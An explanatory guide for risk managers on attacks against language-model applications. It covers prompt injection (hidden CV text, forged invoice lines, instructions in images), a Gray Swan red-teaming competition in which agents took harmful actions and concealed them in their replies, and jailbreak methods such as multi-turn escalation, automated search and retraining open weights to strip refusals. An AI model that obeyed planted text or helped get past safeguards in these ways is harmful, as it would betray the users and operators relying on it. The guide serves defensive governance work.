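# Attacks on large language models: what risk managers and others who govern AI need to know

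## How a language model application works and where it can be attacked

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it reply to text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many products that companies build to answer customers, search documents or handle paperwork. An attack is a deliberate attempt to turn such a system against the people who run or use it. The attacker may want it to leak a customer's file, pay out money, write something its maker has tried to block, or stop working.

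An attacker can often attack a language model with a few sentences of plain English, placed in an email or web page that the model will process, instead of looking for a mistake in the software as an ordinary intruder would. This works because of how these systems handle text.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The claimant's car was", the token "damaged" might get a high probability and "purple" a low one. The software that runs the model picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. Producing a short letter takes several hundred rounds. According to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), identical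 inputs to such systems may produce different outputs. An attack that failed in an auditor's test may therefore succeed later, even if nobody has changed anything.

A model's rules for calculating probabilities come from training, not from a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. Developers first collect text, much of it from the public internet, and filter it. In pre-training, the model then makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

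The resulting "base model" continues text fluently but is poor at following instructions and rarely refuses requests. Further training changes that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates the process with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its developers first trained the base model on a small set of ideal answers. They then had people compare different outputs and used the comparisons to build a second program that scores outputs as those people would. Finally, they trained the model to produce text that scores highly.

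A model's refusals come from the same process. Training strengthens the tendency to refuse, which is stored in the same weights as everything the model learned from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target this later training to recover capabilities that the developer tried to curb. One way is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce output that its safeguards should block.

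Most companies that use a model do not train it. They pay for access over the internet or download the weights, so a weakness in one popular model can appear in many products. The developer also cannot vouch for every sentence the model learned from. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs 11 trillion tokens of training text. No team could read that much, and some of it comes from websites that outsiders can alter.

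### From model to application

Companies deploy applications, which combine a model with data sources, tools, filters and access rights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Anyone who approves such a product should distinguish the model from the application, because a supplier's test of the model reveals little about the files and accounts that a particular application connects it to.

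In this invented but ordinary example, an insurer has built a claims assistant. Customers email their claims to an address that the assistant monitors. For each claim, the assistant looks up the customer's file, checks the policy and drafts a reply, which a claims handler reads and sends. Handlers can also ask the assistant questions in a chat window. If a claim looks straightforward and is for less than $500, the assistant can approve the payment without human approval.

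When a claim arrives, the application assembles one long text, called the context, which is the model's entire input. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the insurer's developers' standing instructions to be polite, follow the policy wording, never disclose one customer's data to another, and approve nothing above the limit. The application then adds the handler's question, if there is one, followed by the customer's email and whatever it has fetched from the insurer's records. The model predicts the tokens that follow. Nothing from this claim carries over to the next one unless the application stores it and adds it to the new context.

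Engineers call the fetching step retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval. The model's weights contain no information about a claim that came in this morning, so the application searches the insurer's records for relevant passages and copies the best matches into the context. The assistant can then quote the correct policy clause. However, the search typically selects passages by relevance, regardless of who wrote them. A customer file holds the insurer's notes alongside letters from the customer, estimates from garages and perhaps a doctor's report, and the search may return any of these.

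Tools let the model's output trigger actions. The developers list the available actions in the context, such as opening a file or approving a payment, along with the format for requesting each one. When the model produces text in that format, ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next round of prediction. An application that works in this loop is called an agent, and the claims assistant is one. Its model produces the text that a payment program acts on, so anyone who can control that text can control the payment. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, equates the possible damage with the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

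### One channel for instructions and data

Older software had a related problem, and engineers found good remedies for it. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and on many early websites a visitor could type a fragment of SQL into a form and have the database execute it. Developers can now send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar protection for computer memory, in which engineers put code where a program can execute but not overwrite it, and data where the program can overwrite but not execute it.

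A model, by contrast, receives instructions and data through the same entrance. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separate channels. In the claims assistant, the insurer's rule about the payment limit and a sentence on page two of a garage invoice are both stretches of tokens in one sequence, and whoever wrote the invoice can make that sentence look like a rule. If the model then departs from its developer's or user's instructions, the result is a prompt injection, the attack that the security organisation OWASP ranks first for such applications. The injection is indirect when its author does not use the application but controls a document, web page or message that the application reads.

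Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, describe how a model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using the same conversion regardless of the token's source. The word "approve" yields the same numbers in the system prompt as in a stranger's email, and those numbers include no tamper-proof mark of where the word came from. Later steps combine information from all positions in the text, so the email's content enters the calculation that determines whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool.

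Applications wrap each part of the context in labels that show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the idea as "trust layers", with system instructions at the top, the user's instructions below them and material from tools at the bottom. Models tend to respect these layers, but not always, so an attacker can have a computer search for wording that gets through. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

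*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that the labels may have little effect. The researchers showed a model identical passages under different labels and trained a detector on its internal activity, so that the detector could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the detector to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With correct labels, it gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all labels and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's, so the result depended on the style of the passages rather than their labels. This test covered only one conversation and one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found a similar pattern in other models. The detector's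 readings were also related to the success of attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the detector registered the least confusion about the text's source to 70% where it registered the most.

Better training might be expected to close the gap. Pant and colleagues proved that it cannot do so with certainty, as long as trusted and untrusted text pass through the same processing and the model's own output decides what happens. Part of their argument concerns the best detector that anyone could build to tell, from the numbers inside the model, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

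½ × (1 − D),

where D measures how far the two sets of numbers differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At D = 0 the detector does no better than a coin toss. At D = 0.9 it still errs 5% of the time, and it is perfect only if the two sets never overlap. The rest of the argument rests on the limits of training, which covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can disguise the same content in endlessly many.

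The proof has limits. At the point where tokens first become numbers, overlap between instructions and emails is certain because they share words. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and cite successful attacks as support. The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often attacks succeed, so a model that resists nearly every attempt would be consistent with it. It also does not cover decisions that a separate program makes. If the insurer's payment software compares each sum with the $500 limit, no wording in an email can make it skip that check, though an attacker might still obtain a payment below the limit, such as $499.

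### Where outsiders reach the claims assistant

Any text in the context can act as an instruction, so the people who oversee the assistant need to know who can put text there. They also need to know who could have influenced the model before the insurer acquired it.

| Way in | Who can put something there | When it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed claim and its attachments | Anyone who knows the address | When the assistant opens the email |
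| Customer file | The customer, garages, doctors, lawyers for the other side | Whenever a search returns the passage, perhaps months later |
| Tool results, such as a garage's web page | Whoever runs the site or can edit it | When the assistant calls the tool |
| Notes and drafts that the assistant saved earlier | Anyone whose text influenced them | When the application pastes them back in |
| Chat window | Claims handlers, or an outsider with a stolen login | During the conversation |
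| Past claims, if the insurer trains the model further on them | Earlier claimants | After the next round of training |
| Web text used in pre-training | Anyone who publishes online | Once a model trained on it is in use |
| The model itself and its add-on software | The supplier, or someone who tampers with the supplier's product | From installation |

Much of the text in the customer file comes from outside the insurer, even though the file sits in the insurer's own password-protected database and a risk register would probably list it as internal. Outside text can also shape the assistant's saved notes. A note influenced by a misleading email in March may look like the insurer's own work by June.

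A claimant who sends an email writes text that the assistant reads, but is not a user of the assistant. If the insurer opened the chat window to customers, the claimant would become a user who could try one wording after another and see the replies. That would create a new exposure even if the model, the system prompt and the tools stayed the same.

### Two questions for sorting attacks

Researchers have given these attacks many names. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers and reduced them to 2,521 distinct attacks; one technique appeared under 29 names. A coarser scheme is more useful for oversight. Any attack can be classified using two of the questions Vassilev and colleagues ask, which are what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls.

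NIST's taxonomy lists four goals an attacker may have. The first is to disrupt service, so that claims pile up unread. The second is to corrupt results, for instance to get a bogus claim approved or an inconvenient fact left out of a summary. The third is to obtain private information, such as another customer's medical report or the system prompt. The fourth, which NIST calls misuse enablement, is to get past the owner's restrictions on the system's use, for instance to have the claims assistant write malicious software.

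An attacker may control part of the training data or be able to send queries to the model. An attacker who controls what NIST calls resources can change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use. An attacker who controls the model itself can alter its weights, as can anyone who downloads an openly published model. The main classes of attack fit into this grid as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker controls |
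|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by a user | Any of the four goals | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | To disrupt service, corrupt results or obtain private information | Documents the model reads |
| Jailbreak | To enable misuse | Queries |
| Misuse of an agent's permissions | Mostly to corrupt results or obtain private information | Queries or documents the model reads |
| Data poisoning: planting material in the data a model learns from | Mostly to corrupt results, sometimes to disrupt service or enable misuse | Training data |
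| Backdoor: behaviour hidden in a model until a trigger appears | To corrupt results, obtain private information or enable misuse | Training data or the model itself |
| Compromise of a model supplier | Mostly to corrupt results or enable misuse | The model itself |
| Extraction of training data, hidden instructions, private documents or the model's workings | To obtain private information | Mostly queries, sometimes documents the model reads |
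| Exhaustion of resources | To disrupt service | Queries or documents the model reads |

Sources use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Many writers use them almost interchangeably, while Vassilev and colleagues treat a jailbreak as one form of "direct prompting attack". An auditor can usually resolve the ambiguity by asking what the attacker wants and controls.

The question about control is the more useful of the two when an organisation examines its own system. The insurer cannot know what every future attacker will want, but it can find out who can write to each of its data sources. It also cannot rely on outsiders not knowing how its assistant works. Vassilev and colleagues also grade attacks by how much the attacker knows, and they consider those that need little or no knowledge the most practical, because the attacker works through interfaces that are open for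 normal use.

The volume of research does not show where a given company is exposed, either. Iyer and colleagues list 507 types of attack, some still hypothetical. Of these, 377 aim to get past a model's safety training and only 68 aim to hijack systems and tools. The insurer has more to fear from the smaller group, because its assistant can approve payments. That group includes 45 of the 49 types of indirect injection, which work through outside documents. These figures count published ideas, not incidents, and they leave out attacks on training.

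NIST's taxonomy also leaves out conventional cyberattacks on the computers that host a model, but the insurer still has to deal with them. A thief with a database password can copy the customer files without using the model.

### Attacks on models and attacks that use models

People also use "AI attacks" to mean criminals using models as tools against other targets. GAO describes two cases from 2026. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign against devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June an investigation revealed that attackers had used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and refine ways for it to escape detection. GAO also points to more convincing phishing messages and to deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people.

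The claims assistant could meet both kinds. A claimant who submits an AI-generated photograph of a dent is using AI to commit insurance fraud. The picture may fool the assistant, but it would fool a human handler in the same way. If the claimant instead hides instructions to the assistant in the claim form, they are attacking the model, and a human handler who saw the text would just find it odd. One kind can also be a step towards the other, as when someone jailbreaks one company's model to get help defrauding another company.

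NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Barbara Cuthill, one of the profile's authors, expects every organisation to have to deal with all three, but the remedies differ. Stronger logins and a phone call before any change of bank details help against phishing improved by AI, and would make sense even for an insurer that used no AI. Hidden instructions in an invoice threaten only a company that has a model read its invoices. The important decisions there are which texts the model may read and what its output may trigger.

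## Prompt injection: when a model obeys text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection, in which text in the context makes a model depart from its developer's or user's instructions, takes two forms. In the direct form, the user is the attacker and types the text in. For example, a claims handler who resents the $500 limit might write a chat message disguised as a notice from the developers raising it. In the indirect form, an outside attacker plants the text in something the application will read. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation calls indirect attacks on agents "agent hijacking" in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

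A direct attack usually targets the organisation that runs the application. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an indirect attack often harms the user, who asked an ordinary question and does not know that a third party has interfered with the answer.

An attack is a prompt injection only if the model has instructions for it to override. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, uses this condition to separate injections from jailbreaks, which target the model's own safety training. Getting a company's support chatbot to ignore its instructions and recommend a competitor is an injection, even though the recommendation is harmless and no safety training forbids it.

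The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C links it to a September blog post by the software developer Simon Willison and to a report by the company Preamble about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Researchers usually credit the indirect form to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, which appeared as companies were starting to connect models to search engines and email. With those connections, an attacker no longer needed access to the application.

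Indirect attacks have also tended to succeed more often than direct ones. In a public competition in spring 2025, indirect attacks worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. OpenAI's figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the success rates at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two OpenAI rates come from different tests, so the size of the gap between them means little.

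### A job application with a hidden sentence

David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses software that has a model score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds a sentence to the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. White text on a white page would hide the sentence from a human reader. Software that extracts text from documents generally ignores colour, so the model receives the sentence in the same form as the rest of the CV.

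The application pastes the developer's instruction and the CV into one context, where the planted sentence makes an approval more likely. If the model approves the candidate, the application adds them to the interview list, because its developers built it to treat the model's output as the answer to their own question. David C counts this last step as part of the vulnerability. Developers mix their instructions with an outsider's text, then rely on the response as if the model reliably kept the two separate. The candidate has not broken into any system, and a conventional security log would show nothing unusual.

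In July 2025 a researcher demonstrated a similar trick on Google Gemini's email summaries. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) describes an email with a command in white, zero-size type, which led Gemini to add a false security alert and a fake support number to its summary. The attack depended on the reader calling that number. Some days later, Kev Breen of the security company Immersive found that the trick still worked, but the summary in his test began by mentioning that the email contained a hidden warning, which would have alerted many readers.

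At the time, neither Google's spokesperson nor the Gartner analyst Dennis Xu had seen criminals use the method. Xu also doubted that defenders could solve the problem by looking for invisible text. An attacker could use grey type instead of white, or put a visible sentence in a 20-page email, the kind of document people summarize instead of reading closely.

### The same attack on the claims assistant

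Suppose a claimant sends the insurer a $480 garage invoice for worn brakes, which the policy does not cover. The terms and conditions on page two include a line, worded like one of the insurer's own file notes, which states that the claim has passed the coverage check. Because the line looks like a record of a completed check, the model may skip the check and request payment. The payment software then confirms that $480 is within the $500 limit and pays the claim without a handler seeing it.

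Human review would stop some attacks of this kind, but an attacker can try to mislead the reviewer too. The other driver's lawyer might send a letter that sets a deadline for a reply, with a footnote asking any software that summarises the letter to leave the deadline out. If the assistant complies, the handler reads a summary that is accurate except for the missing deadline, and approves a reply that fails to address it. To catch the omission, the handler would have to read the original letter, which is the work the insurer bought the assistant to avoid.

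Vassilev and colleagues list other effects that researchers have demonstrated. An injected sentence can make the model do a long, pointless task before it answers, tell it not to use one of its tools, or have it forward a user's emails to the attacker. The damage these could do depends largely on the permissions and memory the insurer has given the assistant.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

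David C wrote his article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) because he kept meeting security professionals who thought prompt injection was a new version of SQL injection. He considers the comparison dangerous because of how engineers fixed SQL injection.

Suppose an insurer's website asks for the customer's surname. Older websites pasted the entry between quotation marks in a database command, such as "find the customer whose surname is 'Smith'". A customer named O'Brien could break such a site by accident, because the apostrophe ended the quotation early and the database tried to read "Brien" as part of the command. Attackers typed an apostrophe on purpose and followed it with their own command, which might copy or change the entire database.

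Developers now send the command and the entry separately, as a parameterised query. The command contains a blank for the surname, and the database fixes what the command will do before filling in the surname. If someone types a command into the box, the database treats it as a surname and searches for a customer with that name. The protection does not depend on recognising attacks, so rewording an attack does not help the attacker. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, and after a decade of breaches it is now rare on websites.

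A language model has no separate blank for data, because instructions and data reach it as one sequence of tokens. Its work also requires the data to influence its output. A database can look up O'Brien without the name affecting what the command does, but a recruiter who uses a model to score a CV wants the CV's wording to change the answer. If engineers sealed the CV off completely, the model could not score it.

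Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection and SQL injection similar. They and David C agree that the cause is the mixing of instructions with data, so they disagree mostly about what the comparison leads people to expect. A risk owner, the person who answers for a system's risks, may hear "SQL injection" and expect a supplier to fix the problem so that it can come off the risk register. David C argues that prompt injection will have to stay on the register.

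He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that wrongly uses its own rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. An archive clerk who holds all the keys makes the same mistake by fetching a confidential file because a slip in the in-tray asks for it. Ordinary software can prevent this by attaching the requester's identity to each request and checking that person's rights before acting. A model's request for a payment, however, is computed from the whole context, and nothing in the request shows whether the handler's question or the garage's invoice led to it.

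David C concludes that organisations can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but cannot remove the risk, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated, and he is writing about current models. His argument and the proof by Pant and colleagues would not apply to a design that kept trusted and untrusted text separate throughout.

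### Does training models to rank instructions change this?

Developers have tried to supply the missing boundary by training models to give some parts of the context more authority than others. In the ranking that several of them publish, as Damianakis and Psounis summarise it, the developer's own hard rules come above the system prompt, while retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and tool results have no authority, however official they sound. A model that always followed this ranking would score the CV and ignore the planted sentence.

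Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that even a written reminder of the ranking can have a large effect. The company gave 11 models routine tasks and planted a harmful request in a tool result, worded as if it came from the user, such as a request to forward a security code to an outside address. It ran each model with and without a short policy in the developer's instructions saying that only the user's request counts. On one set of 949 attacked tasks, the policy cut the attack success rate from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Reflection's own model, Beam. Two of the models had no failures on these tasks even without the policy.

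However, the planted message was always the same, and Reflection AI states that the results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. It also commissioned Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, to attack Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts at indirect injection rarely worked, but the attacker could still succeed in most scenarios by persisting. The two tests used different software and tasks, so persistence may not explain the whole difference in results. Even so, a buyer who saw only the first result would have a much more favorable view of Beam than one who saw both.

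The best evidence against the NCSC's position came in July 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With extra safeguards in place, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the safeguards checked what the model read for signs of injection, and a separate program reviewed risky actions before they took effect. Without these safeguards, 3.70% of attacks succeeded.

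Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios also does not show that every attack will fail. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that the product will face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. They are not a random sample, because future attackers will choose their wording after seeing how the product behaves. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. In June, Willison (2026) was impressed that 6,000 attempts in a public challenge had failed, but he still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

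Training has therefore made the NCSC's argument a weaker guide to how often attacks will succeed. A single crude attempt like the one in the CV will now usually fail against a well-defended product. Prompt injection still differs from SQL injection for the reason David C gives, because a parameterised query protects against every possible entry, while a trained model resists most of those that people have tried.

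### The Gray Swan competition

The largest published study of indirect injection, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), analyses the results of a competition that Gray Swan held in late 2025 with the British and US government AI institutes and several leading AI companies. The organisers built 41 scenarios, each with an ordinary task for an agent, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful action for the attacker to bring about. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

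Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers disguised the models' names. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of the planted text or of what the agent had done. A program checked whether the action had occurred, and a second language model graded the reply. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to stay hidden because users mostly read only the final reply. Many products also keep a log of the agent's steps, but the logs are too long and complicated for most people to check.

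The requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also concealed the attack. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of harmful actions came with a reply that concealed the attack. An insurer would want to know both rates, because a payment that the assistant reports may still be lost, but the handler has a chance to ring the bank.

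Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because the competition gave attackers advantages they would rarely have in practice. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew the exact action they had to trigger, and saw how the agent responded to each attempt. Someone attacking the claims assistant would not know its system prompt or how it words a payment request, and might learn only weeks later whether an attempt had worked.

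The bound applies only to attacks completed in a single turn by the agent, so it excludes attackers who build up to their goal over several exchanges. It also reflects the results of a mixed group that included many beginners, in which a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack.

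The success rate per attempt can overstate or understate the risk. If the rate is 0.5%, far fewer than one in 200 incoming emails will hijack the assistant, because nearly all emails contain no attack. But an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used to compare models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The winning attacks had much in common. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The most successful general strategy, planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning, succeeded in 4.3% of attempts. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models tend to recognise the source of a passage by its style rather than its label.

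Attacks succeeded 17 times as often per attempt on the least resistant model as on the most resistant. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to injection, and it could easily have arisen by chance. They also tried successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition, while attacks that had beaten the least resistant models seldom worked on the most resistant. An insurer that switches to a cheaper model could therefore become vulnerable to attacks that its old model resisted, even if it changes nothing else in the application.

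Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, up to August 2026, and says it uses its contests to find new attack techniques and build standard tests from them (Gray Swan, 2026). One of these tests contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The Space Lab reports results on this test from summer 2026, in which attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, their chance within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

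In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's newer models did best, with Gemini 4 Argon compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, and models with openly published weights generally did worse than the others. These figures can't be compared with the 0.5% and 8.5% from the competition, which count single attempts by people rather than repeated attempts in a standard test. They do show that Google went from last place to first in about a year, while other companies were still releasing models that almost any persistent attacker could hijack.

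### Instructions in pictures and sound

Many models also accept images and sound. The software converts these into lists of numbers, as it does with words, and processes them all in the same calculation. A claimant could photograph a dented door with a sheet of paper on the seat behind it, and a sentence on that paper could work like a sentence in the email. A caller could also speak the sentence in a voicemail. Damianakis and Psounis treat such cases as ordinary prompt injection by a different route, because the model still responds to readable or audible words.

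The Gray Swan competition included attacks of this kind. In eight scenarios, the agent operated a computer by looking at screenshots, and the attacker's text appeared in an advertisement or sidebar on the screen. Attackers succeeded in 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% where agents received text from tools and 2.51% where they worked on software code. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often through screenshots than through tools (16.2% versus 8.9%), as did attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%). The tasks also differed, so these figures do not prove that text in pictures is more dangerous. They do show that such attacks can succeed, and an insurer that scans only the text of incoming emails would miss instructions placed in photographs.

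An image can also mislead a model without containing any words. A computer can search for pixel changes that alter the model's output but are too small for a person to notice. The technique is older than today's chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made vision software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Damianakis and Psounis leave such images out of their classification because the images contain no instruction that anyone could read. Such an image could lead to the same unauthorised payment by the insurer, but a handler who studied the photograph afterwards would find nothing suspicious.

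### Where injection shades into something else

The definition of prompt injection covers text in plain view as well as hidden text. Suppose a garage's website openly asks AI assistants to mention its premium windscreen, and a claims handler asks an assistant for a list of nearby garages. If the reply includes an advertisement for the windscreen because the page asked for one, the model has departed from the handler's request. This is a mild prompt injection.

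If the assistant instead reports that the page contains a message to AI systems, it has treated the message as information and nothing has gone wrong. It might also mention the windscreen because the page explains that the customer's car needs that type of glass. That would be ordinary persuasion, though the reply might read exactly like the advertisement. To tell persuasion from obedience to an instruction, a tester could delete the sentence addressed to AI systems, keep the facts about the glass, and run the request several times with each version of the page. If the replies mention the windscreen only when the sentence is present, the model was following an instruction.

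Sometimes a user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. A handler may ask the assistant to fill in a garage's form according to the notes printed on it. Under Reflection AI's policy, documents may supply facts for the task but not instructions about what to do next. A model that applied this strictly would be little help with the form. The handler has authorized the model to follow the notes, but only to fill in the form. A request on the form for the customer's bank statements would go beyond that, and the model has to judge which instructions the handler's request covers.

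The invoice for the worn brakes raises a different problem because the planted line was a statement, not a command. An inflated repair price is also a false statement, but it misleads the assistant about the car, and it could mislead a human handler in the same way. The line about the coverage check is prompt injection because it misleads the assistant about which of the insurer's rules it still has to apply. A filter that looks only for commands would miss it.

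Text can have the same effect when nobody intends harm. An assistant processing a new claim might find an employee's old note in the customer's file saying "approve and close" and apply it, even though the note referred to a claim from last year. This is an error, not an attack, but the weakness is the same. An insurer that records only malicious cases would miss this warning that its assistant follows instructions it finds in the insurer's files.

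## Jailbreaks: when a user gets past a model's refusals

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets a model to produce something that its provider's safeguards should block, such as malicious software or instructions for making a weapon. The provider is the company that trained the model or sells access to it. By contrast, an outsider wrote the hidden line in the garage invoice, and it caused the claims assistant to act against the insurer's interests.

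The victims of a jailbreak are often not part of the conversation. Suppose a claims handler gets the assistant to write messages to trick pensioners out of their savings. The insurer's files and payment limit are unaffected, and the pensioners bear the loss. The provider has to fix the weakness, because only it can retrain the model or change its built-in filters. The insurer decides who may use the chat window and keeps the logs that would identify the handler. It may also have to explain why the messages came from its account.

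### Why refusals fail

Vassilev and colleagues name two causes of jailbreaks. In one, which they call "competing objectives", an attacker looks for wording that sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The attacker might surround a harmful request with instructions about tone, format or a role to play, which together can make the model unlikely to refuse.

The other cause is that pre-training teaches a model to read a huge range of languages, codes and styles, while refusal training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary forms. The model may therefore be able to read a request in an unusual form even though the request is unlike anything it was trained to refuse.

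Developers have largely blocked the best-known tricks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried six of them, including coded text and stock role-play, on two Anthropic models. Of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. The attacks that still worked mostly used plain language and a plausible setting, such as professional research, so a filter that looks for strange characters would miss most of them.

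### Persuasion, automated search and retraining

An attacker can spread a jailbreak over several turns, starting with harmless questions and moving gradually towards the forbidden one. Each reply becomes part of the context, so the harmful request follows a long, cooperative conversation, and no single message needs to look alarming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that users can also divide a harmful project into permissible steps across separate sessions, accounts and products.

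Attackers can also automate jailbreaking. One model writes a request, the target model replies, and a third model scores how harmful the reply is. The first model then uses the score to write a better request. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this requires only the ability to send queries. An attacker can also search for jailbreaks on a model with public weights, where the internal calculations are visible, and then try them on closed models.

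The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes such a search at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

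Someone who downloads a model with public weights can weaken or remove its refusals by training it further on examples of compliant answers, without having to persuade it. The altered model then runs on the attacker's own computers, so the provider cannot filter requests, read logs, close an account or recall the copies. Models altered to remove refusals are easy to obtain, and Franco used two to write attacks automatically so that they would not refuse the task.

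In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, estimated that models with public weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can get less of it from a model that no longer refuses. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for biological models with public weights, but that further training could still undo the protection.

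An insurer that runs such a model on its own servers takes over much of the provider's role. It has to supply filters and monitoring itself, and it should check that the copy it downloaded is the developer's original.

### Universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers for a harmful project, and the model should refuse to give any of them. If each answer requires a separate jailbreak and 5% of attempts succeed, the attacker will need about 200 attempts on average, and every failure gives the provider another chance to notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker does the difficult work once and can pass the method on to less skilled people.

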